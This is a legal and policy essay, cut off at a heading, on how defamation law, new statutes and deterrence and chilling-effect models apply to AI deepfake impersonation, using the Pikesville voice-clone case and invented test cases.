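# Liability for AI Impersonation: Which Laws Could Deter It Without Chilling Speech

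## What synthetic impersonation is, and four cases to test the law on

Synthetic impersonation is realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by artificial intelligence, that show an identifiable real person saying or doing something they did not. Most people call this a deepfake. Software that clones a voice or redraws a face is now cheap enough for anyone with a private grudge to use. Legislators have responded with new crimes, new rights to sue and new duties on websites, adding to much older law such as defamation. These laws differ in which offenders they reach and in how much lawful speech they put at risk. One American case from 2024 raises most of the difficulties.

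### The Pikesville recording

On 17 January 2024, a clip spread on social media in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, Maryland, seemed to insult Black students and the area's Jewish families. Eiswert told detectives the same day that he had never said the words, that he thought AI had produced them, and that he suspected the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien. Eiswert had opened an inquiry into a $1,916 payment Darien had arranged for his own roommate, and had talked to Darien about not renewing his contract.

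Fifteen months later, prosecutors described in court how Darien made the clip. According to *'Life will never be the same'*, the Baltimore Banner's court report (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025), they said he searched for "AI Voice Cloning", bought a subscription on a website he found, and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had had with Eiswert in 2023. Someone then edited the output and added background noise to make it more convincing. Early coverage, including Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024), had pointed to the OpenAI and Microsoft chat tools Darien had opened on the school network, but prosecutors traced the voice to the cloning site.

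The file reached the public through one email, which three school employees, including Darien, received from an unfamiliar address around 10 p.m. on 16 January. The Banner reported that one of the other two told police she had forwarded it to a student "who she knew would rapidly spread the message", to the press and to the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Half an hour after the email, the file was on social media. A Baltimore crime account on Instagram posted it, and the activist DeRay McKesson called for Eiswert's dismissal to his nearly one million followers, according to Taipei Times (2024). The BBC's *The racist AI deepfake that fooled and divided a community* reports that one copy was heading for two million views within hours.

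The school system removed Eiswert at once. He received threats, and police guarded his home. Teachers who believed the recording was genuine feared that someone had hidden microphones in the building, and one began making sensitive phone calls from a parked car. When a Banner reporter published the union's statement that the clip was probably AI-generated, many readers took it for an excuse and grew angrier. Months after police declared the clip fake, a neighbour of the school talked about it to a BBC reporter for several minutes as though it were real. Eiswert now runs a different school. The judge who sentenced Darien said that a good part of the community would always see Eiswert differently, whether or not he deserved it.

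Police had a suspect's name on the first day but needed more than three months to make an arrest. Price (2024) reported in the Baltimore Sun that subpoenas to Google, AT&T and T-Mobile led detectives to an internet address registered to Darien's grandmother, and that the recovery phone number on the email account was Darien's own. Police also had a warrant for his phone but could not unlock it for nine months, and only then found the search for cloning software. They would have much less to start with if the target had no idea who might want to hurt them.

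None of the charges was defamation. Prosecutors charged Darien with disrupting school activities, theft, retaliating against a witness and stalking. Maryland had no law on AI impersonation, and the school charge, the one that fitted the recording best, carried at most six months. In April 2025 he entered an Alford plea to that single count, meaning that he accepted that prosecutors could prove the case without admitting guilt, and the judge gave him four months in jail. That is little to fear, the more so for anyone who reckons on never being found. (His far longer exposure came from a separate federal case. He pleaded guilty to sexually exploiting a child, an offence with a fifteen-year minimum, and a judge sentenced him in November 2026, as Segelbaum (2026), in *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced*, reported. It had nothing to do with the recording.)

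Eiswert also sued Darien and the school system, alleging that the school system had hired carelessly and refused to correct the record. The parties settled on undisclosed terms, The Banner reported. Maryland's legislature eventually passed a statute against harmful AI impersonation, which took effect on 1 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the clip.

### Where the term stops

People who heard the clip thought they were hearing Eiswert himself, whereas readers of an anonymous post claiming that he had ranted about Black pupils would have had to decide whether to trust the poster. This is the main difference between synthetic impersonation and an ordinary lie, and the listener's belief can survive some checking. Alfie Malone, a Baltimore postman and podcaster, told the BBC that he had compared the clip with genuine recordings of Eiswert, found that they sounded alike, and shared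 it.

Parody can use the same software and be just as realistic, but the parodist expects the audience to get the joke, either because the content is labelled or because nobody could take it for fact. A film-maker who clones a dead politician's voice to read that politician's letters, and says so on screen, is making a labelled re-creation, so the audience again knows what it is. But anyone can crop out a label in seconds, and the file then works as an impersonation when it is reposted. A sexual forgery is a fake nude or sexual image of an identifiable person made without consent (US federal law uses the term "digital forgery"). A label hardly helps here, because the image injures the person in it even if no viewer believes it is real.

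Voice-cloning fraud uses the same tools but is a different wrong. Scammers call grandparents in a grandchild's voice and beg for money. The victim is the person who pays, and the grandchild's reputation is unharmed. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints about AI scams in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to The Banner. Fraud law already covers taking money by deceit, so these scams matter here mostly as a comparison.

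An impersonation can also cause several kinds of harm, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Damage to reputation changes what other people think of the target, and can lead to a lost job or contract. Injury to dignity is a loss of control over one's own face and voice. Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, argues that a law built only on economic loss misses this injury, and would in practice protect mainly the famous, whose likenesses have a market price. He gives the example of Taylor Swift, who had to make her political opinions public to counter a fake that showed her endorsing Donald Trump. Impersonation can also cause fear, which in Pikesville spread from Eiswert and his family to the school's staff. The audience is harmed too. Students, parents and neighbours formed beliefs about Eiswert, and about how safe they were around him, from something that never happened. Legislation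 does not always cover all of these harms. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026), the state's new statute, defines "harm" as physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages, so damage to reputation counts only where it leads to one of those.

### Four cases

Pikesville had an unusually careless offender and a victim who guessed right. To compare laws fairly it helps to hold some invented facts fixed.

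Case A is an unlabelled fake recording of a private person making racist remarks. It resembles Pikesville, except that the target holds no position that might lead a court to treat them as a public figure, and nobody knows who made the recording. Almost everyone would agree that the maker should be liable, but finding the maker and collecting damages would be hard.

Case B is a parody video of a candidate for office. Its creator labels it as parody, but someone else reshares it without the label, and some viewers believe it is real. A law that punishes the parodist for what the resharer did punishes the wrong person.

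In case C, a political committee publishes an unlabelled AI image attacking an official. The speaker is known and can pay, but courts protect political speech most strongly. Cases like this are already common. The sponsor of the Maryland statute pointed to AI-generated ads that a Virginia Republican committee had run against the state's governor. In September 2026, a federal judge ruled that Montana could not stop a political committee from using such ads in that year's election (Lutey 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

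Case D is a fake nude of a classmate, made with an app and posted from a throwaway account. Goodyear describes users of Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X, doing much the same to classmates and colleagues. The image has almost no value as speech. As in case A, the person who posted it is hidden, and may well be a teenager without money. The companies behind the app and the platform are easier to find, though Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

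### The free-speech rules any such law must meet

In the United States, all of these laws must satisfy the First Amendment, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. It limits damages awards as well as prosecutions, since a court order to pay is also an act of government. Judges first ask whether a law is content-based, meaning that an official has to look at what somebody said to know if the law applies. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based, while a limit on loudspeaker volume at night is not.

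Courts presume that content-based laws are invalid. To defend one, the government normally has to pass strict scrutiny, which Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) describes as proving that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A law fails if a less restrictive measure would achieve the same end, and most laws fail this test. Judges are even more suspicious of laws that favour one viewpoint. In *Chiles*, decided in March 2026, the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that strict scrutiny applied to Colorado's ban on talk therapy meant to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity, as SCOTUSblog reported. A statute that punished only unflattering fakes of officials would also invite the objection that it favours one viewpoint.

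A few historic categories of speech lie outside this protection. The list in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) includes incitement, obscenity, defamation, speech integral to criminal conduct, fighting words, child pornography, fraud and true threats. Case A probably counts as defamation. Case D may count as obscenity, or as child pornography if the classmate is a minor, though neither category applies automatically. Falsehood is not on the list, and under *Alvarez* it can't simply be added.

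In 2007, Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water district board, falsely told a public meeting that he had won the Congressional Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act made that lie a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The government argued that false statements have no value of their own and so deserve protection only where punishing them would deter true ones. Six of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to strike the Act down.

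Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, answered that the Court's harsh remarks about falsehood all came from cases where the lie did further legal harm, as in defamation or fraud. Even there, courts often require a knowing or reckless falsehood, which libel law calls actual malice. That requirement exists to protect more speech, and Kennedy refused to treat it as permission to punish lies in general. The Act covered a lie told to anybody, anywhere, for any reason. He then applied strict scrutiny, which he called "most exacting scrutiny", and found that the government had shown neither a causal link between such lies and damage to the honours system nor any reason why counterspeech would not work. Alvarez's neighbours had realised he was lying before the FBI began to investigate.

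Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, reached the same result using a less strict test that weighed the harm to speech against the law's purpose and the alternatives. He noted that laws against lying nearly always contain some limit. Fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie, and laws against impersonating officials may require that somebody acted on the deception. Congress could write a narrower statute, such as one requiring proof of specific harm. He also warned that prosecution is especially dangerous in politics because it can change an election. Three justices dissented, arguing that knowing lies about hard facts have no value and that the Act deterred no valuable speech. In 2013 Congress rewrote the law to cover only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit (Hudson, *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*).

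Neither opinion on the winning side had five votes, so lower courts have two tests to work with. Under either, case A looks quite unlike *Alvarez*. It has an identifiable victim and a plain causal link to the injury, and in Pikesville counterspeech failed for months and at first made things worse. A statute limited to knowing fakes that cause serious harm to a real person therefore has a good chance of being upheld. The argument is weaker for case C, the setting Breyer warned about, because an official attacked by a fake image has a press office and reporters ready to print the denial.

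Defendants can normally argue only that their own speech was protected. Under the overbreadth doctrine, they can also have an entire law struck down if it punishes a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately punish. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on depictions of animal cruelty because, as written, it also covered hunting videos. A deepfake law written for case A that didn't require deception or harm would also cover the parodist in case B. The person who made the recording in case A could then have the law struck down as overbroad and avoid liability under it.

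In *Stevens*, the Court also called it "startling and dangerous" to decide which speech the First Amendment covers by weighing social costs against benefits. Most other democracies openly weigh them. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, protects expression but permits restrictions that meet three conditions. The law must define the restriction clearly enough for people to foresee it. The restriction must serve one of the listed aims, which include protecting the reputation or rights of others. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", which the European Court of Human Rights reads as answering a pressing social need and being proportionate, taking into account the severity of the penalty. The Convention's protection of private life can also make reputation a right, so judges in cases like A often have to weigh one right against another.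 In *Axel Springer v. Germany* (2012), the court listed factors to weigh, including whether the publication contributed to a debate of general interest, how well known the person was, and whether the content was true.

Article 19 of the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 states have joined, has a similar structure, and the UN committee that monitors the covenant insists on the least intrusive measure that will work. A European judge with case C would expect the official to tolerate more than a private person, count the fabrication against the committee in that case, and closely examine the size of the fine. This approach gives the legislature more room than it would have in the United States, but it gives the satirist less certainty in advance because the outcome depends so much on the facts of each case.

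## How liability deters, and how it chills lawful speech

The free-speech rules limit which laws a legislature may pass. Whether a permitted law does any good depends on whether offenders still decide to go ahead with fakes, and whether lawful speakers decide to drop material that a court might mistake for a fake. Economists and legal scholars have modelled both decisions, and the models are simple enough to work through with numbers.

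### The offender's decision

The standard model of deterrence comes from Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Let b be the gain over that alternative, p the chance that a court holds the offender liable, and s the penalty. The offender gets b even if held liable, so the offence yields b − p × s on average and is worth committing whenever b is greater than the expected penalty, p × s. For an impersonator, b may be revenge or amusement, measured as the sum the offender would give up to have it.

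A furious ex-employee or a fifteen-year-old doesn't do this arithmetic. Becker's answer was that the theory needs only that people offend less when p or s rises, not that they have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. Even this weaker assumption fails for anyone who thinks p is zero.

Becker also noticed that catching people is expensive while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome, the state can halve p, double s and get the same deterrence for less money. By this logic, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. This appeals to a legislature that can write a large fine into a statute but lacks the detectives to trace throwaway accounts.

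Liability deters only to the extent that the offender can pay. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they have nothing more to lose. A person therefore gains by offending when b > p × min(s, w), where b is the benefit of the offense, p the probability of being held liable, and min(s, w) the smaller of the liability s and the offender's wealth w. Shavell was modelling accidents, in which people choose how much care to take, but the limit on what a court can collect is the same when someone does harm on purpose. For a young offender, w should include any future wages that a creditor could reach.

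Suppose an anonymous offender like the one in case A owns $10,000 and faces a 2% chance of liability and a $5,000 penalty (the numbers are invented). The expected penalty is 2% of $5,000, or $100. If the legislature raises the penalty thirtyfold, to $150,000, the court can still collect only $10,000, so the expected penalty rises to just $200. If instead the penalty stays at $5,000 and better tracing raises the chance of liability to 20%, the expected penalty is $1,000. An offender who values the revenge at $500 would be deterred only by the better tracing. The higher penalty would have more effect on an offender with $1 million, raising the expected penalty from $100 to $3,000.

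Earlier economists tended not to distinguish defendants who cannot be found from defendants who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan proposed separating the two in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. The distinction matters for impersonation because tracing an account raises p but does not change w. The teenager in case D may present both problems, while the political committee in case C presents neither.

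Shavell considered several ways around the wealth limit. Compulsory insurance works for drivers, but nobody can make an anonymous impersonator buy a policy. The threat of prison can deter people who have no assets to lose, though prison is also costly for everyone else. If the offender in the example would give $40,000 to avoid four months in jail, a 2% chance of that sentence is an expected penalty of $800, four times the highest expected penalty from damages. But the chance may well be lower than 2%, since prosecutors need stronger proof than civil claimants and police have other crimes to investigate.

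Legislators can also make a richer party liable for the harm, as the law sometimes does with parents and employers. According to Shavell, this reduces risk to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the offender's behavior. A parent may have some control over a teenager's phone, and a company that sells voice cloning has some control over its software. The form of liability also matters, because a company that takes proper care escapes liability under a negligence rule, while under strict liability care only makes it less likely to have to pay. Negligence therefore gives a small company with little capital a stronger reason to take precautions.

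### Certainty against severity

Criminologists have tested whether the likelihood or the severity of punishment deters more. In the studies reviewed in *Deterrence* (Nagin 2013), police presence consistently deterred crime, whether departments hired more officers or deployed them differently. Lengthening prison sentences that were already long had at most a modest effect. In Becker's model, people who respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity must be risk-seeking, which seems plausible for offenders.

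Nagin's later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, offers another explanation, which is that offenders fear censure by other people. Exposure brings much of this censure whatever the eventual sentence, and it does not depend on how much money the offender has. The student who made the image in case D may be far more afraid of a parent or head teacher finding out than of a judgment for damages.

Deterrence depends on the offender's own estimate of p, the chance of getting caught. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarises Nagin's work as showing that even draconian punishment does not deter effectively if criminals think that chance is slim. Someone who posts from a throwaway account probably puts it close to zero.

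This evidence concerns policing and prison, so applying it to impersonation involves some guesswork. Patrols deter partly because people can see them, and voice-cloning websites have no similarly visible enforcement. The case for certain rather than severe penalties still seems strong, because raising penalties beyond what offenders with little money can pay adds little deterrence.

### The lawful speaker's decision

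A chilling effect is the same deterrence acting on people who have done nothing wrong. Lawyers mostly rely on the account in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), which *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) sets out in detail before criticising it. Schauer argued that people hold back speech they know to be lawful because courts make mistakes, so a rational speaker has to allow for "the fallibility inherent in the legal process". A vague statute adds uncertainty about what is lawful, and defending a claim costs money even for a defendant who wins.

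All courts make mistakes, so lawmakers have to choose which errors to risk. Schauer argued for rules that err in favour of speech, because he thought it worse to punish protected speech by mistake than to let some harmful speech go unpunished. Justice William Brennan had reasoned similarly for the Supreme Court in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). He worried that critics of officials would keep quiet about things that are true because they doubted they could prove them in court or feared the expense of trying.

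In the matching model of chilling, the expected cost of speaking is q × (d + e × s), where q is the chance that somebody sues the speaker, d is the cost of the defence, e is the chance that the court wrongly finds the speaker liable, and s is the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the satirist in case B faces a 1% chance of a suit, a defence cost of $50,000 and a 10% chance of wrongly losing. With a penalty of $5,000, the expected cost is 1% of $50,500, or $505. With a penalty of $150,000, it is 1% of $65,000, or $650. Defence costs account for $500 of either figure, so they cause most of the chilling effect.

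The satirist therefore faces five times the expected cost of the anonymous offender, mainly because someone who signs their work is easy to sue. The table also includes two variations, one with a cheap way to dismiss weak claims early and another with a rule so loose that an innocent defendant loses half the time.

| Invented scenario | Anonymous offender | Lawful satirist |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $5,000 | $100 | $505 |
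| Penalty of $150,000 | $200 | $650 |
| Penalty of $5,000, with the offender's chance of liability raised to 20% by better tracing | $1,000 | $505 |
| Penalty of $5,000, with defence costs cut to $5,000 by early dismissal | $100 | $55 |
| Penalty of $150,000, with a 50% chance that the satirist wrongly loses | $200 | $1,250 |

The thirtyfold penalty raises the offender's expected cost by $100 and the satirist's by $145. Better tracing raises the offender's by $900 and adds nothing to the satirist's if the satirist already publishes under a real name. The rules for unmasking have to protect critics who need anonymity. Early dismissal, the aim of anti-SLAPP laws, removes most of the satirist's burden without helping the offender in case A, whose fake would not qualify for dismissal.

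The last row shows when the size of the penalty matters to lawful speakers. If courts rarely make mistakes, large awards are mostly a problem for the guilty. If a statute is vague, or imposes liability regardless of what the speaker knew, innocent people face large awards often enough to change their behaviour. The person who made the fake in case A almost certainly knew it was fake, so requiring proof of knowledge makes the victim's claim only slightly harder to win. The resharer in case B may honestly have believed the video, and if so, the same requirement decides the case.

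A knowledge requirement lowers e, but d may hardly change, or may even rise, if the parties have to exchange documents and question witnesses about what the defendant knew. The requirement protects speakers well only where a judge can dismiss a claim before that stage.

Both models leave out attitudes to risk. A cautious publisher may treat a 1% chance of losing $200,000 as much worse than a certain cost of $2,000. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of a penalty than to its probability. If offenders like risk and publishers dislike it, a possible penalty of $150,000 mostly deters lawful publishers. The model also assumes that the satirist can afford to fight a claim. A satirist with little money may have to delete the video when the first lawyer's letter arrives, and nobody would record that as a case.

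Liability can also deter too much speech because speakers don't receive all the benefits of what they say. The satirist might earn $300 from a video that thousands of people enjoy or learn from, and would drop it at an expected cost of $505. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) makes the related argument that the Constitution protects speech partly for its benefit to society, so courts should take deterred speech more seriously than the deterred exercise of other rights.

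### How much chilling researchers have found

The evidence for chilling is weaker than the theory. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, calls the conventional account narrow and empirically weak. He cites the law professor Leslie Kendrick, who surveyed the scholarship and case law and found the factual basis "flimsy". Kendrick also argued that fear of chilling is not a good reason to reject strict liability for speech. On this view, courts that insist on proof of intent are relying on a guess about how speakers behave. The guess seems reasonable for satirists who face a realistic threat of suit, but the satirist's numbers above are invented, not estimated.

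Researchers can rarely count speech that never happened, so they look for indirect evidence. In 2004 Chris Dent and Andrew Kenyon compared the contents of Australian and American newspapers, which work under very different libel laws. The American papers, which are protected by the actual-malice rule, printed defamatory allegations more often, as the theory of a chilling effect predicts. But the two countries' newspapers differ in much besides libel law, and some of the allegations missing from the Australian papers may have been false and rightly left out.

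Penney's own studies mostly concern surveillance. One used Wikipedia traffic and found that people read fewer articles on terrorism-related subjects after Edward Snowden disclosed the scale of US government monitoring in 2013. This shows that people can avoid lawful activity when they feel watched, though reading an article is very different from publishing a parody. Penney has also studied monitoring by companies and the automated notices that copyright owners send to have material removed. These notices are the closest to a deepfake law because they too threaten ordinary users with a legal claim they may not understand.

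Penney also proposes that people who are unsure of the rules conform to what others do, so a chilling effect changes what they say as well as whether they speak. A satirist might still make the video but replace the realistic face with a cartoon one. A count of abandoned videos would leave out this change, and the formula for expected cost does not account for it either.

American courts have no agreed way of handling the problem either. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky found the word "chill" in 110 of the 839 Supreme Court cases that mention both speech and the First Amendment. The Court has never set a test for when a claim of chill entitles someone to sue, or for when chill makes a law invalid. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), it turned away plaintiffs who said that Army surveillance had inhibited them, because a "subjective" chill was no substitute for a specific harm. In other cases it has struck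 down laws out of concern for chill alone. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky want courts to strike down a chilling law as a whole unless the government can show that narrower relief would be enough or that the law is justified. That approach would make it easier for satirists to challenge a deepfake statute before anybody enforces it, but courts would sometimes strike down a law that also covers case A.

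### What happened when countries banned sexual forgeries

Sexual forgeries provide the most direct evidence on deterrence. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. Of the respondents, 2.2% reported being victims of deepfake pornography and 1.8% admitted to some form of perpetration. People in countries with specific laws against deepfake pornography still reported both, so Umbach and colleagues concluded that such laws are inadequate to deter perpetrators.

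The survey isn't enough to support that conclusion. Even if a law halved the number of offenders, a survey would still find some. To measure deterrence, researchers would need the rate before the law, or a good estimate of the rate without it. Both percentages may also be too low, since people hide what they have done and victims don't always know about it. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a separate report on a multinational survey, notes that victims may not know about images that somebody creates or shares in secret. This matters for deterrence because a person who never learns of a forgery can't report it, so the offender's p is close to zero.

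Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, measured activity before and after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. This US federal law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them when notified. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, a large site devoted to such material, shut down and blamed the loss of a critical service provider. The researchers treated the two events as one shock and followed three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025.

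For each site, they combined its other pornographic sections into a comparison group, weighted to track the section for sexual forgeries before the shock. The estimated effect is the gap that opened between the two afterwards. To see whether a gap that size was unusual, they ran the same calculation on the other sections, which the law should not have affected.

Activity went up. On one forum, the section for fakes gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to the comparison. A 4chan board where users ask for sexual images gained about 3,294 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% were requests for sexual forgeries, mostly of people who seemed to be private individuals. Users often described them as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates, so case D is an ordinary request there. On the third site, posts tagged "AI-generated"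 rose by about 103 a week, while posts tagged "Fakes" and "Celebrities" did not change significantly.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock moved activity between sites without reducing it. They compare it with 2018, when two large sex-advertising sites closed after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Advertising on offshore sites rose within months. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

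The design can't separate the effects of the Act from those of the closure, as the paper acknowledges, and some of the increase may have come from MrDeepfakes users moving to other forums. On the first forum, the rise began in mid-March, before the House vote and around the time of a British online-safety deadline. Image generators were also improving throughout, which would have increased posts of fakes but not posts in the comparison sections. Activity might therefore have grown even faster without the law. The data do rule out a large, immediate fall.

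The study also did not test sustained enforcement. The platforms' duty to remove images began only in May 2026, after the data end, and the researchers saw no sign of removals on the sites they followed. In Becker's terms, the Act had announced a new penalty (s), but users had little reason to revise their estimate of the probability of punishment (p). The study also covers only sexual forgeries. Fakes like the one in case A are harder to follow over time, because their makers don't gather in a labelled section of a forum where a researcher can count posts.

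### Four questions for each law

The models suggest questions to ask about defamation law, the newer statutes and the duties on companies. The first is which party a law reaches (the maker of a fake, the person who reshares it, the platform or the toolmaker) and whether that party can pay or has something else to lose. The next is how likely enforcement is, which depends on whether the victim learns of the fake, whether anyone can trace it, and whether a prosecutor or a lawyer would take the case. A large penalty does little to offset a low chance of enforcement when the offender has no money.

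The state of mind that a law requires largely determines which mistakes courts will make, and so whether the honest resharer in case B is at risk along with the liar in case A. A law can also burden innocent defendants with lawyers' fees and months of waiting before a judge can dismiss the claim, as well as any award at the end. That burden can be enough to stop a satirist with $300 to gain from publishing, even if the satirist would eventually win in court.

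## Civil suits for defamation, false light and emotional distress

Defamation is the oldest law available to victims of synthetic impersonation. It lets a person seek money from anyone who damages their reputation with a falsehood, whatever tool they used. Written or recorded defamation is called libel, and spoken defamation is called slander. False light and intentional infliction of emotional distress are newer claims covering some of the injuries that defamation leaves out.

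*Deepfakes & Policy Implications of the First Amendment & Right of Publicity*, a law student's post for Fordham IPLJ, lists the elements of defamation. The claimant must show that the defendant presented a false statement about them as fact, communicated it to someone else, was at least negligent, and harmed their reputation.

### Whether a fake states a fact

The Pikesville clip only implies, through the voice, that Eric Eiswert made the remarks, so a defendant could argue that it asserts nothing. The best answer to that argument is *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), in which the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson complained that the journalist Janet Malcolm had put words he never spoke inside quotation marks. The Supreme Court accepted that a made-up quotation can be defamatory, either because it has the speaker asserting something untrue or because saying such a thing would make anyone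 look bad. The second reason closely fits the Pikesville clip, and listeners trust a recorded voice more than quotation marks.

*Masson* also held that altering someone's words does not make a quotation false unless the change materially alters the meaning. So if a political committee makes a fake video of an official reading aloud a sentence the official really wrote, a libel claim would probably fail.

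Calling something an opinion doesn't protect it either. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper column had accused a wrestling coach of lying under oath, and the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable reader could take the column to assert provable facts. Donald Trump's suit against CNN raises the same question. The network repeatedly called his claims about the 2020 election a "Big Lie", at times alongside images of Hitler, and in November 2025 a federal appeals court held the phrase too ambiguous to be proved false. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Klugh, Halpern and Brito, 2026), Trump's request for Supreme Court review, argues that the label and the images together made factual accusations. The Court asked CNN for a response in September, according to its docket for *Donald J. Trump, Petitioner v. Cable News Network, Inc* (2026). The outcome could matter for AI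 images. A drawing of an official in a Nazi uniform is probably comment, while a believable fake photograph of the same official at a neo-Nazi rally looks like a statement of fact.

A label or an obvious absurdity defeats the claim because a reasonable viewer would not take the content as fact. In *New Times v. Isaacks* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court threw out a libel suit over a newspaper satire in which a local judge jailed a six-year-old for a book report. Some readers had believed it, but the court asked how a reasonable reader would understand the whole article. A label that viewers are unlikely to see, such as one in the last second of a long video, gives much weaker protection. Voice clones may also offer fewer clues than the *Isaacks* article did, since a satirist who makes the speech plausible can rely only on the label.

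### Identification, publication and time limits

The face or voice in a fake usually identifies its target, but fakes can injure other people too. The speaker in the Pikesville clip says "Kathy, I'm done", and the public quickly decided that Kathy was the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert. She sued in June 2026 and said that people had called for her resignation and that her husband slept with a baseball bat nearby, The Banner reported. It should not be hard for her to prove that the clip refers to her. But she says nothing in it, so she must persuade a court that being spoken to in that way was itself damaging.

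She may also be too late, because Maryland allows one year to sue for libel or slander and she filed more than two years after the clip spread. Eiswert filed on 7 January 2025, about ten days before the deadline. Most states set limits of one to three years, and an anonymous maker can use up much of that time by staying hidden.

A defamatory statement is published once anyone other than the person it defames receives it, and under the common law anyone who repeats a libel publishes it again. Eiswert's complaint, as The Banner described it, therefore named Darien and also two teachers who had allegedly passed the recording on without trying to authenticate it. It also alleged that the superintendent had implied the clip was genuine by condemning the language in it. Because the case settled, no court ruled on either theory.

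### Sullivan, Gertz and fault

Until 1964, a defendant in many American states could lose a libel case even after taking every care. L. B. Sullivan, who oversaw the police in Montgomery, Alabama, won $500,000 over a civil-rights advertisement that contained several minor errors. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award and required public officials to prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Officials must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". In 1967 the Court extended the rule to public figures.

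In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), a magazine of the far-right John Birch Society had called Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer suing a policeman over a fatal shooting, part of a Communist campaign against the police. The U.S. Supreme Court held that states could choose their own standard for private claimants so long as they did not impose strict liability. Most chose negligence. The majority reasoned that private people have fewer effective ways to reply and so are more easily hurt (quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *During final opinions week, the Supreme Court quietly upheld a free press*). The target in case A is private even if the fake makes them notorious, because the Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming them. State courts have disagreed about whether a school principal like Eiswert is a public official.

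Even the stricter standard is easy to meet against the maker of an unlabelled fake because, as the Fordham post points out, people who make deepfakes know that the content is false. Satirists are the exception, since they know the words are invented but don't expect anyone to believe them. The court in *Isaacks* therefore asked whether the publisher knew, or recklessly ignored, that readers would take the satire as fact. The claimant's main difficulty is proving who made the fake, and Darien never admitted it.

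Resharers are much harder to hold liable. The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that recklessness requires the publisher to have had serious doubts about the truth, so passing something on without checking is not enough. If Eiswert counted as a public official, he would have had to show that the teachers suspected the clip was fake. If he was a private figure, he would have had to show only that they were careless. The Baltimore postman who compared the clip with genuine recordings before sharing it would have a good defence under either standard. Courts generally judge the publisher's state of mind at the time of publication, so someone who shared the clip in the first hour doesn't become liable by leaving it up after the police declare it false.

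For many people who reshare a fake, the question of fault never arises, because Section 230 protects users of online services as well as the services themselves. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), California's Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had reposted someone else's article. On that reading, a person who knowingly reposts another's fake may escape liability for defamation, but someone who edits it or adds false claims is responsible for what they contributed.

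### Efforts to overturn Sullivan

Alan Dershowitz, a retired Harvard law professor, asked the Supreme Court to abandon the actual-malice rule after losing a suit against CNN, which he said had misrepresented a speech he made at Trump's first impeachment trial. The Court refused to hear the case on 29 June 2026. Only Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch wanted to hear it, two short of the four votes needed. Thomas (2026), in *Alan M. Dershowitz v. Cable News Network, Inc*, wrote that the rule has no basis in the Constitution's text or history, and that the founding generation thought public figures had, if anything, stronger claims than others. In an earlier case, Gorsuch had questioned whether the rule still encourages people to take part in public life, given how little recourse it leaves them if they are defamed.

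A similar request by the casino owner Steve Wynn failed in 2025. Trump's petition against CNN concerns only what counts as a factual statement, so *Sullivan* looks secure for now.

Overturning *New York Times v. Sullivan* would do little to deter impersonators, who know that their fakes are false. Reporters and people who reshare fakes would be more exposed to lawsuits, since an official could sue a newspaper that had carefully but mistakenly treated a viral fake as genuine. Under *Gertz*, that care would still be a defence, but the newspaper might have to prove it to a jury.

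### False light and emotional distress

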